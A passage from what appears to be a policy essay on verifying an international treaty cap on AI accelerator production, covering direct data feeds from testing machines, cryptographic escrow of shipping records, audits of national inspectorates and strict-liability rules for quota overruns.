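The host's right to reject inspectors can undo much of this. Rejecting ten of the fifteen honest candidates would raise the chance of an unreliable pair to 22 percent. The chance would be about 7 percent if the treaty allowed only three rejections.

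### Taking data straight from the machines

Inspectors could also receive test results before anyone can edit them. Each testing machine would send its results to the international inspectorate and the fab's own database at the same time, much as China's air monitors came to report directly to the central government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing rules on AI computing in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

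The same paper argues for tamper-evident equipment, since tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic. This could be enough for a fab if the treaty penalizes missing data, for example by counting every hour without a signal as an hour of production at full speed. A plant that makes a million accelerators a year would then use up about 2,700 units of its quota for each day its meters were off. Avellar and Grunewald suggest further safeguards for data centres that would suit a packaging line, such as cameras with built-in cryptographic credentials, each placed in view of another.

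A meter covers only the production line it is attached to, so inspectors would still need the memory balance. They could use what Harack and colleagues call cryptographic escrow, in which a party commits to information before revealing it. A firm could publish a short code calculated from its shipping file, and changing even one number in the file would change the code. If Taiwanese packagers and South Korean memory makers both published their codes before seeing each other's figures, neither could later adjust its books to match. The two governments could still agree on false totals in advance, but they would have to do so every month and keep the details consistent for each customer.

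### Auditing the national agency

An outside auditor can test the host's inspectorate by repeating some of its work. Suppose the agency checks 500 batches a year and auditors recount 20 of them without warning. If the agency has falsified 10 percent of its results, the auditors have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If it has falsified only 2 percent, the chance drops to 33 percent. Recounts are therefore good at catching an agency that habitually copies the company's figures, but much less likely to catch one that lies only about a few important batches, unless auditors choose their sample using foreign memory records.

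Harack and colleagues also mention having an international body judge whether a country has put agreed standards into its law, or having states send experts to assess one another. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses such mutual evaluations. Similar reviews of a chip inspectorate would show whether it had enough staff, legal powers and independence from the fab. But a government complicit in overproduction could pass these reviews, because it could hire excellent inspectors and still tell them what to certify.

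The Commerce Department audit is more encouraging because the US government's own auditors criticised BIS. A treaty could require each host to publish such audits in full. That would help most in countries where auditors can criticise a ministry without losing their jobs.

### Making the host responsible for the total

Even a reliable count doesn't show whether the host government knew about the extra chips, and complicity is very hard to prove. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that Serbia was not complicit in the Srebrenica genocide, because Bosnia had not conclusively proved that Serbia's leaders knew the forces they were supporting intended genocide. The court did find that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide. But it interpreted this as a duty to use all reasonably available means, whether or not they succeed, and it awarded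 no compensation.

Treaty drafters call this a duty of conduct, as opposed to a duty of result. Article I of the MIRI draft requires that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, and a court could read "prevents" as only a duty of conduct. If the parties used similar wording for a chip quota, a host could respond to an overrun by listing its laws, inspectors and training courses, as France did when it defended its fisheries controls.

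Under a duty of result, a party must keep the output of fabs on its territory within the quota, and it is responsible for any excess whether or not its officials knew. Similarly, under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a state that launches a satellite is liable for harm the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under the convention and other rules, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

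A duty of result would sometimes penalise an honest government whose chipmaker had deceived it. That government could recover the penalty from the firm, especially if the fab's licence provided for this. The duty would give every host a financial reason to look for overproduction and to keep its inspectorate independent and adequately funded. Other governments would also not need to decide whether a minister had seen the true output figure.

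The parties would still have to agree that an excess existed. Since scrap and stock make any count slightly uncertain, the treaty might ignore differences of up to 2 percent between the host's figure and the international one. For larger differences, the international figure could stand unless the host explained the gap with records that inspectors could check. To avoid a vote that one party could veto, the treaty could cut the host's next quota automatically.

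Under strict liability, a government that discovers an overrun late in the year is penalized if it reports the excess but may escape any penalty if it keeps quiet. The treaty could set a higher penalty for breaches that outsiders find. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of finding the excess, reporting it gives the host a lower expected penalty only if the penalty for concealment is more than 3.3 times the penalty for a reported breach. At 10 percent, it would have to be more than ten times as large, and governments would be much less willing to sign such a treaty.
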